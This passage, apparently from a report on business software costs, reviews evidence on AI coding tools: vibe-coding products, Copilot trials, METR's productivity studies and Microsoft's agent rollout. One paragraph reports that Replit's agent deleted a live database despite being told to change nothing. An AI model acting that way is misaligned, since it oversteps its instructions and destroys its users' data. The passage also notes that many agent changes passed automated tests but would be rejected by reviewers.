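In 2025 a new group of products, including Lovable and Replit, removed the drawing step. The wholesaler's sales manager can now type a request for a page for entering customers, with a manager's approval required for limits above £5,000. An AI model writes the program and creates the database table, and the page appears beside her text a few minutes later. If she types a correction, the model rewrites the code. Many people call this vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025 for accepting a model's code without reading it closely.

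This is RAD's cycle of prototype and correction, shortened from days to minutes and done without a developer. Unlike many low-code platforms, these products usually write ordinary source code, which a customer can take elsewhere. But someone who can't read the code can't check that the approval rule applies on every page.

Lovable had 146 staff and annual recurring revenue of $500 million, according to a June report (Stan, 2026, *Lovable*). The company says 80% of the people building with its product have no technical background, and 80% plan to earn money from what they make. In September its chief executive, Anton Osika, argued that the person with the problem should build the fix (Constantin, 2026, *“We’re way past vibes,” says Lovable’s Anton Osika*). Martin had made much the same case for letting managers write their own reports.

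This works most clearly for personal tools. Scheinfeldt (2026), in *Vibe coding, one year later*, describes how an academic replaced a swimming log that its makers were withdrawing. The commercial alternatives could not turn his typed notes into data, so he built his own log with Anthropic's Claude and added gym workouts, which the old one had never recorded. Because he is the only user and knows exactly what he wants, he avoids most of the specification, training and support that make business software expensive.

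Products for paying customers have had a more mixed record. Lovable publicised three small companies that had built their products with it and reported annualised revenue of €90,000 to €700,000 within months. Brodzinski (2026), in *You (Still) Can't Vibe-Code a Product*, checked on them in September and found that one, Quicktables, had been sold quietly and seemed to be finished. He takes this as evidence that nobody can build a lasting product this way. One quiet sale is weak evidence for that, because young companies often fail however they write their software.

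Nobody has yet reliably measured how much non-programmers save. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) found the evidence on productivity contradictory, in sources ranging from randomised trials to vendors' blog posts. The main trials it covers tested professional developers.

The known failures mostly involve things a non-programmer would not think to ask for. In many Lovable applications, the page in the user's browser connects directly to the database, and access rules determine who may read which records. If the rules are missing, the application looks and works the same, but any visitor who knows how can read the whole customer table. In spring 2025, staff at the competitor Replit checked 1,645 applications made with Lovable and found 170 that exposed users' information.

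That July, Replit's agent deleted a live database that held records on more than a thousand executives. Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to change nothing. He was able to restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to keep test and live databases apart automatically, as professional teams had long done by hand.

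## The GitHub Copilot experiments

Professional programmers had AI help several years before non-programmers began describing whole applications to a model. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, previewed its coding assistant Copilot in June 2021 and released it to the public a year later. Researchers soon tested it in randomised trials, a method almost never used on compilers, 4GLs or CASE tools. The trials below mostly cover the assistants of 2022 to 2024, which were far weaker than today's tools.

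### What the assistants did

The first version of Copilot suggested code as the programmer typed. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, used the text around the cursor to predict what the programmer would type next. Suppose a programmer working on a billing system types the first two lines below. Copilot shows the third in grey, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it.

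```
# Late fee: 2% of the balance per month overdue, at most 10%
def late_fee(balance, months):
    return balance * min(0.02 * months, 0.10)
```

The suggested code does what the comment describes. But it charges a negative fee to a customer who has overpaid, because that customer's balance is negative, and someone who knows billing has to notice the error. Microsoft's developers accepted only about a quarter of Copilot's suggestions.

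GitHub then added Copilot Chat, which let programmers ask in a side panel what an unfamiliar function did, or request a test for it, and copy the answer into the program. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) dates Copilot Chat's general release to between October 2023 and May 2024. Programmers still ran the code, read the error messages and decided what to do next.

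### What a randomised trial can establish

Most older comparisons, such as those between Visual Basic and COBOL projects, could not separate the effect of a tool from the effects of the kinds of teams and tasks it was used for. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool at random. With enough people, both groups have about the same mix of skill and motivation, so the tool is the likely cause of any difference too large to be due to chance.

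Researchers usually report the difference with a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, researchers cannot rule out that the tool had no effect. The result also applies only to the people, the work and the version of the tool in the trial.

### A small web server

The most quoted result comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and gave 45 of them Copilot, with a one-minute video on how to use it. The other 50 worked without it but could still search the web.

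Every participant had to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The program had to read a request for a file and return the file, or the right error code if the file did not exist or the request was invalid. It did not have to handle a real network connection. Participants could see the twelve tests their program had to pass, and the clock stopped when it passed them all. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

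Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%, with a confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Someone who needs 55.8% less time works 2.26 times as fast, so the usual summary, "55.8% faster", understates the result.

The confidence interval is wide because the groups were small and programmers' times varied a lot. Four people, all working without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes, but the result held up when Peng and colleagues excluded them. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which had a commercial interest in Copilot. The task also suited Copilot because it had a complete specification and involved no existing system, and the public code that Codex learned from included many web servers.

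### A logging service at Google

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 96 of Google's full-time engineers in the summer of 2024. The researchers wanted a test closer to everyday work, so they replaced the web-server task with one that used Google's own code and tools. Each engineer received ten files with 474 lines of unfamiliar C++ code and had to turn them into a service that recorded messages from an invented product. The task required learning how Google's storage system worked, editing existing code, writing new code and updating the tests.

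Half of the 96 engineers could use three AI features. One completed code, one adapted pasted code to the code around it, and one edited selected code according to a typed instruction. All the engineers had training on these features before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups, so the groups differed only in whether they could use the features.

Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for seniority and for how much each engineer normally coded, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, with a confidence interval from 40% less time to 3% more. The unadjusted difference was statistically significant but the adjusted one was not, so the trial is moderate evidence for a gain of uncertain size.

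### Three companies

Both of those trials timed people on one task. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how many pull requests developers completed per week in their normal jobs. It used experiments that Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer had run on their own staff in 2022 and 2023.

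Microsoft emailed a random half of its participants an invitation to use Copilot. Accenture randomly selected developers in Southeast Asia, trained them and asked managers to encourage them to use Copilot. The manufacturer invited all its participants in random order over about six weeks. In the table, the intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either side of each estimate, and the last column gives each company's weight in the combined estimate.

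| Company | Developers analysed | Change in completed pull requests | 95% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| All three | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% | 100% |

The combined gain of 26% has become the standard figure for AI assistants in real jobs, but it is less reliable than the sample of 4,867 developers suggests. More precise estimates get more weight, so the manufacturer had 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight, while Microsoft had nearly two-thirds of the weight. The estimates differ widely between companies, but their confidence intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the differences.

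The data were noisy because developers complete pull requests irregularly. At Microsoft, the average developer completed no pull requests in nearly two out of every three weeks. Accenture's developers completed about one every eight weeks.

The 26% also applies only to developers who took up the tool. In the first two weeks of Microsoft's experiment, only 8.5% of the invited group signed up, and the figure passed 40% only after two reminder emails five months later. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited therefore understates the effect on users. To correct for this, Cui and colleagues in essence divided the difference in output by the difference in use. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the invited group completed 3.9% more pull requests. The correction turns this into a gain of 22% for users, which implies that use in the two groups differed by only about 18 percentage points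 on average. It also multiplies any error in the 3.9% by more than five.

When a manager offers the tool but leaves its use optional, the average effect includes people who don't use it. Across Microsoft and Accenture, this average was 4.7%, not significantly different from zero. Adoption later rose to about three-quarters of the invited group at Microsoft, so 4.7% is too low for a company where nearly everyone uses an assistant.

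Accenture is the closest of the three to a supplier of custom business software. Its developers work for clients in banking, insurance, telecommunications and public services, and according to Cui and colleagues, their pull requests change a client's live system and pass through several stages of review. Accenture's estimated gain was the smallest. Developers who used Copilot there also tried to build their programs, or turn the code into something that runs, 92% more often, but the share of successful builds fell by 17%. This looks like trial and error, with developers accepting a suggestion, checking whether it builds and trying again. At Microsoft the success rate hardly changed, and reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests.

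Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial in April 2023, when it laid off 42% of the participants. Among those who stayed, Copilot users completed an estimated 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including that trial lowers the combined estimate of the gain from 26% to 21%.

### Newer and more senior staff

At Microsoft, developers with less than the median time at the company (somewhere between two and four years) completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, while longer-serving colleagues completed 13% more. The gains were 40% for developers in junior grades and 7% for those in senior grades. Newer staff were also more likely to try the tool and to keep using it. Neither difference in gains was statistically significant because the data were so noisy, but the other two measures of output, saved code changes and builds, showed the same pattern.

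Among Peng's freelancers, too, those with fewer years of experience appeared to gain more. At Google, however, more senior engineers gained slightly more from AI, if there was any difference. In their review, Wittig and colleagues found that several studies report larger gains for juniors, but results for seniors range from small gains to losses, and one study suggests that only experienced developers benefit.

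A supplier that staffs its projects with many junior programmers might therefore save more than one that uses a few experts. But senior colleagues often review juniors' pull requests, so extra ones take up some of the experts' time.

### From a set task to a real job

The three results look inconsistent partly because they use different units. A 26% rise in output means each piece of work takes 21% less time (1/1.26 = 0.79). The table converts all three to the same unit.

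| Trial | Time per piece of work | Output in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, web server | −56% | +126% |
| Paradis and colleagues, adjusted | −21% | +27% |
| Cui and colleagues, real jobs | −21% | +26% |

The Google trial and the field experiments agree almost exactly, which is partly luck given their intervals. The web server is the exception.

Paradis and colleagues thought the most likely reason for the difference was that Peng had hired freelancers with very varied experience, while they had tested Google engineers. Other trials suggest that the task mattered more, and that company employees can also gain a lot when the exercise suits the tool. According to *Vibe Coding*, the consultancy McKinsey tested more than forty of its own developers on set tasks and found savings about as large as Peng's. Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Dear Diary*, cite a trial at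 ANZ Bank in which programmers doing set exercises gained 42%.

Time spent on other work explains much of the remaining gap. Suppose Copilot cuts the time needed for a share s of a developer's weekly work by 55.8%, as it did for the web server, and does nothing for the rest. The week's work then takes 1 − 0.558s of its former time, and output rises by 26% if s is 0.37. In the survey of developers' weeks described earlier, writing code took 29% of the time and debugging another 14%. So the tool could have been as good at coding in real jobs as in the experiment and still have raised total output by only about a quarter. It was probably less good at changing a large old system than at writing a small new program, and it saved some time on other work.

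*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of productivity published between 2022 and 2025 and found the same decline. It expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much programmers' results normally vary. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations (with an interval of 0.09 to 0.58), about the same size as the 21% saving at Google. Laboratory trials averaged 0.73, studies in companies 0.19 and studies of open-source projects 0.01. The last two averages were not significantly different from zero, and the company figure is rough because it comes from only three studies.

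The roughly seven studies with the fewest design flaws tended to find smaller effects than the others (0.08 against 0.50), though the difference could be due to chance. The average effect did not rise as newer studies came in, even though the models were improving. This is weak evidence about the agents of 2026, which came too late for the analysis.

### Whether more code changes mean more software

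Cui and colleagues treat a pull request as a unit of work whose typical size stays stable within one company, so they compare percentages within companies rather than counts between them. The assumption is reasonable over a few months, and data from two open-source AI projects, vLLM and SGLang, give it some support. Li and colleagues found that the size of the typical merged pull request in these projects hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, while the number per month rose about twentyfold. They do not claim that AI caused the rise, and much of it came from a growing number of contributors.

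Even if requests stay the same size, their purpose can change. Suppose a team completes 100 requests a month, of which 20 repair earlier faults and 80 add something new. With an assistant it completes 126, but hasty suggestions raise the share of repairs to 30%. About 88 requests now add something new, a gain of about 10%. None of the three field experiments recorded what the requests were for.

If completed requests do measure software, these assistants lowered its cost, because they were cheap compared with programmers. The highest price that freelancers who used Copilot in Peng's trial named averaged $27 a month, or $327 a year, which is 0.2% of the cost of a $150,000 programmer. By the unit-cost formula, a 26% gain then lowers the cost of a programmer's output by 20%, and the 4.7% gain from offering the tool lowers it by 4%. If programmers make up 60% of a supplier's costs, its total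 costs fall by about 12% in the first case and 2.5% in the second.

### Trials that found no significant change

In a 2022 laboratory study, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman found no significant difference in the time programmers needed with and without Copilot.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a trial in two stages. In the first, the median time to finish a programming task was 30.7% shorter for developers with AI assistants. In the second, other developers changed the resulting code by hand, without knowing who had written it or how. They worked about as fast on code written with AI as on code written without it. Their times varied so much that the trial could have missed a moderate difference in either direction, but the result is still mildly reassuring about maintaining code written with AI.

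Trials often show no significant change only because they are too small. Butler and colleagues ran a three-week trial at a large software company that ended with 35 developers who had just received Copilot and 29 who had not. In Cui's data, the average Microsoft developer completed 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49. With that much variation, the standard error in a trial of this size would be about 25% of average output, even if each developer's output were independent from week to week. A real gain of 26% would usually go undetected. Trials this small are better for measuring opinions. The developers with Copilot came to find AI tools more useful and enjoyable, but they did not come to trust AI-generated code more.

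### A company that set a target

The largest recent gains were reported in a study without random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers in 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests per person nearly doubled, but not until April 2026, ten months later. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached 1.5 times the old level with continued use.

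This gain is well above the Copilot result, and the tools had improved a great deal by then. But developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and those choices may explain part of the gain. Reviewers also could not keep up with the review requests. The gain was concentrated in newer code and barely present in old systems. Many organisations run their payroll and billing on old code, so they should expect less than the average gain.

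### What programmers think they gain

Many companies judge assistants by asking their users. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, surveyed 57 developers at a technology company, and 44 of them put their gain at 25% or more. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, received answers from nearly 3,000 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon. While 86% were satisfied with Copilot, about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Satisfaction and time saved were only weakly related, and nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied but reported saving at most half an hour a week.

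Developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can be too low or too high. The freelancers in Peng's study guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, much less than the measured gain. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which AI slowed developers down by 19%, though they thought it had sped them up.

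The review by Wittig and colleagues showed that, across the literature, opinions are more favourable than measurements. Negative results made up 14% of measured results but only 7% of those based on developers' own judgement. Results were also more often positive when researchers only described a tendency (81%) than when they ran a statistical test (54%). A typical study used only five of the 187 measures the reviewers counted.

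Questionnaires can also hide losses, because a developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved" may have been slowed down by the tool or may have seen no difference. Three-quarters of the studies consisted of a single session or survey, too short to show whether early gains last or faults appear later.

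## METR's trials with experienced open-source developers

The earlier positive trials used set exercises or counts of pull requests, and either can make a tool look better than it is. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, instead designed a trial in which developers worked on their own projects and described each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it.

### The early-2025 trial

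Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which publish their code and accept changes from outsiders. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The average developer had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each task went through the same steps:

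1. The developer picked a real piece of work, such as a fault to fix or a feature to add, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours.
2. He forecast how long it would take him with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether he could use AI.
4. If he could, he used any AI tool he liked, or none. If not, he worked without generative AI. In most cases he recorded his screen.
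5. He submitted the change for review, made the corrections the reviewer asked for, and reported his total time.

When the developers used AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. These models were among the strongest in early 2025 but are far weaker than today's.

The 136 tasks with AI took 34% longer on average than the 110 without it. By chance, though, the tasks with AI were slightly harder. The developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes by hand, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

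log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not, and β compares the two cases for tasks that developers expected to take equally long. The estimate of β is about 0.174. Since e^0.174 is 1.19, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A developer who needs 19% more time per task finishes 16% fewer tasks in a week, and each task costs 19% more even if the tool is free.

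Hardly anyone had expected this. The table includes forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts.

| Forecast or result | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks were long. But they misjudged how much AI affected their speed, even after using it throughout the trial. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor.

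### What slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues looked into twenty possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not tell whether the other nine contributed. They called the analysis speculative because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few tasks in each.

The developers' optimism was one of the five factors, since people who believe a tool is helping will keep using it when it isn't. The other four were the size and complexity of the projects, the developers' deep familiarity with them, the AI's often unusable suggestions, and its lack of the developers' unwritten knowledge. One developer explained that the model had no information about what data would pass through the code, so it could not determine that a certain line had to stay to support older versions. Payroll systems contain many such lines. One that looks redundant may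 be there because a single pension fund still sends its files in an old format.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters of them read every line the AI wrote, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. That is about 15 minutes of a task that takes 119 minutes with AI and 100 by hand, not including time spent writing prompts. They saved some time by typing and searching less, but not enough to offset the extra work.

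The slowdown was larger on tasks where the developers rated themselves experts. AI did help where they lacked expertise. One developer estimated that it had saved him three hours on a feature of the version-control system Git that he had never used.

### Objections to the first trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the lower end of the interval is only just above zero. The calculation also treats the 246 tasks as independent, although AI may help some developers more than others, so the uncertainty about developers in general is probably wider than the interval. When Becker and colleagues timed tasks from the screen recordings, they found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports on the same tasks. Extreme assumptions about the tasks that nobody had finished reviewing moved the estimate only to 14% or 23%. These checks make a mistake in the analysis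 unlikely.

Another objection is that the developers lacked practice, since only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had were slowed down about as much as those who had not, and nobody seemed to improve over the first 50 hours. The one developer with more than 50 hours' experience was faster with AI. One person's result is weak evidence, but Becker and colleagues accept that developers may benefit from the tool after much longer practice.

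Developers might also have done more on each task when they had AI, in which case the extra time was not wasted. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. However, the developers who said AI had made them expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others.

Becker and colleagues agree with critics that the developers knew their code unusually well, and do not claim the result holds for most software work. They think AI could bring large gains on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. In business software, staff who have maintained the same billing system for fifteen years are in much the same position as these developers, but a supplier's team that took the system over last month would be working in unfamiliar code.

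### The second trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025, when many open-source developers were starting to use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR paid them $50 an hour.

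| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the second trial, returning developers produced an estimated 22% more in the same time and new ones 4% more, but both confidence intervals include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, advised against taking these figures at face value. They thought AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered the trial only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

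The main problem was that the developers who expected most from AI stayed away. According to METR (2026), by late 2025 a growing share of developers refused to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

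Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three. Across all ten, it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If she submits only the first seven, the trial measures a saving of 10%. The trial still decides at random which tasks she may do with AI, but only among the tasks she submitted.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of theirs. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the average time for the remaining tasks without AI is too low, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

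Agents made it hard to record how long a task took. For example, a developer might ask an agent to correct a billing calculation that would take her an hour by hand. She spends 20 minutes on instructions and checking, and writes a report during the 40 minutes the agent is running. If she records an hour, the trial will show no time saved, even though she did 40 minutes of other work.

Most of these biases shift the estimate in the same direction, so METR considered it a likely lower bound. METR also noted that only a minority of developers and tasks seemed to be missing, which limits the error. Some developers said the quality of their work differed with AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, and others said agents had changed the kind of task they chose to do, but it is unclear in which direction these problems bias the estimate.

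### An outside reanalysis

METR published the data, and a blogger who writes as TFD checked whether AI had helped more on some tasks, or helped some developers more than others. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI saved 6% of developers' time overall. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%.

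The pattern fits METR's explanation, since developers seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would help with, and those were the tasks they withheld. TFD then assumed that half of the work was missing and that its results would have resembled the better ones in the data, and estimated a time saving of about 20%. That would raise output by a quarter, about the same as in the Copilot field experiments.

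TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large saving, including the one-hour cutoff, and did not offer 20% as a best guess. Assuming that half the work was missing is probably too generous, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks, which is weak evidence of how many tasks they held back. But no reanalysis can recover tasks that nobody submitted, such as the one that would have taken twenty hours by hand.

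### Reported speed, value and volume

As trials have become harder to run, METR has turned to other evidence. It surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded.

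Gains in speed and value can differ widely. An analyst who builds a sales dashboard in one hour instead of sixteen has worked sixteen times as fast, but if her company would never have spent sixteen hours on it, the company has gained much less than fifteen hours of work. Value is the better measure for the cost of business software, because a buyer saves money only on software it would otherwise have paid for.

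Respondents also estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

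In another study, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its staff had run in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work by hand, and the estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times the time the staff had spent. METR treats this as a rough upper limit on the time saved. People use an agent where they expect it to do well, and some of the work was not worth doing by hand. The AI model also tended to give longer estimates than the staff.

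The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average. Trials that randomise one task at a time may miss gains from running agents in parallel.

Counts of code exaggerate too. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa used a standard economic model to estimate what that meant for a researcher's output:

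U = [βg^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the multiple by which output rises, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is the factor by which coding speeds up, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. If σ is 0, extra code cannot replace any other work, and the formula gives the same result as the one in the first section. As σ approaches 1, U approaches g^β and people keep spending the same share of their time on coding, so eight times as much code means that g is 8. If that share is a third, U is 8^(1/3), so output doubles. Kwa argued that the true gain for individual researchers was plausibly more than twofold, though still far below eightfold.

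METR also examined Anthropic from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company.

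### Comparing one model with another

METR's latest experiment let everyone use AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, all participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

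Because METR set the task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the pilot compares two models, so it cannot show how much either saves over working by hand. The task, making a program faster, is also easy to score and suits agents well, as the web server task suited Copilot.

### Why a capability score does not measure productivity

METR is best known for measuring what AI models can do alone, which it expresses as a time horizon. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers record how long human experts take on a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance falls to a set level, usually 50%.

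An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026 the longest that METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models were still improving fast and getting harder to measure.

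The trend in time horizons is more certain than the estimate for any single model. Cotra put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), who is outside METR, recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

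Even an exact horizon would not tell a company how much it will save. Suppose a task takes a programmer T hours by hand, an agent gets it right with probability p, and she needs c hours to instruct the agent and check its work. If it fails, she does the task herself. On average she spends:

c + (1 − p)T

An agent might have a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a developer ten hours. If she spends two hours checking its work and does the task herself when it fails, she spends seven hours on average, a saving of 30%. If checking takes five hours, she saves nothing, although the agent's success rate is the same. Checking takes longer in code that nobody understands well, and a mistake in a payroll system costs more than one in a test.

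The automatic tests used to judge AI agents may also be easier to pass than a colleague's review. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real faults from such projects and grades the repairs automatically. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

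The agents had only one attempt, without the feedback a human would get, and the newest model in the study dated from late 2025. Still, the result helps explain why developers in the first trial worked more slowly on real projects when they used the best models of early 2025, even though those models could solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems on their own.

METR's November report also covered tasks that need judgement. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the work on a payroll system comes before the coding and is closer to these tasks than to a benchmark, because no automatic test can check whether a company has chosen the right overtime rules.

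## Microsoft's 2026 rollout of coding agents

METR's second trial had difficulty because many developers no longer wanted to work without coding agents. Microsoft could study such agents without asking anyone to give them up. In early 2026 it offered its engineers two, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI (command-line interface). Microsoft's records showed who used them, on which days, and how many pull requests each engineer merged.

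### How a coding agent works through a task

Both tools run in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. In this kind of agent, an AI model picks the next action, and an ordinary program carries it out on the programmer's computer and sends the result back to the model.

Take the late-fee function from the account of Copilot, which charges a negative fee to customers who have overpaid. The programmer types a request to fix this and add a test. The work might then go like this:

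1. The program sends the model the request and a list of available actions, such as searching, editing a file or running a command.
2. The model returns a search for `late_fee`. The program runs it and sends back the names of three files.
3. The model opens the files and edits the function so that it returns zero when the balance is negative.
4. It writes a test for a customer in credit and runs all the tests. The new one passes, but an old test of the monthly refunds report now fails.
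5. From the error message, the model works out that the report adds up the negative fees, and it changes the report.
6. All the tests pass. The agent opens a pull request with a short description, and a colleague reviews it.

The reviewer has to check step 5 most carefully. The failed test showed that two parts of the system were inconsistent, but not which one was right. If the accounts department records refunds as negative fees, the agent has broken the refunds report, even though every test passes.

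According to Quispe and Xu's *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), no widely used tool could work through a task like this before March 2024, and Claude Code reached general release only in May 2025. On SWE-bench, the benchmark of real faults, the best models solved 2% of tasks in late 2023 and more than 70% in May 2025, though the later figure is for a human-checked subset of the tasks.

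Agents may also widen the range of work one programmer can do. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 GitHub developers, who had used an average of 0.9 programming languages a month. In the month they first used Claude Code, that average rose by 2.5. Some developers probably installed the agent because they were about to start a project in an unfamiliar language, so the agent may not have caused the whole rise. Both researchers have ties to GitHub. The finding still matters for business software, because First Boston built its own tool largely to avoid hiring separate specialists for three kinds of computer. One programmer with an agent might now cover all three, provided she can tell whether its code is correct.

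### Who took up the agents

Copilot had already been available in Microsoft engineers' code editors for several years, so the study measures the effect of adding command-line agents to existing AI tools, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. Almost any engineer could try Copilot CLI, but only certain divisions and individuals had access to Claude Code.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found that colleagues' use of Copilot CLI was the best predictor of whether an engineer tried it. If more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as if none had. If the engineer's direct manager used it, the odds were 82% higher.

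Engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week before the rollout had 34% higher odds of trying the tool than those who had created none, and 31% higher odds of continuing to use it. Regular users of Copilot in the editor were also more likely to try it, but slightly less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they had a familiar alternative. The engineers who took up agents therefore wrote more code to begin with, so comparing their output directly with everyone else's would overstate the tools' effect.

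### The synthetic control

To get around this, Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated how much the adopters would have merged without the agents. The method, called a synthetic control, went as follows:

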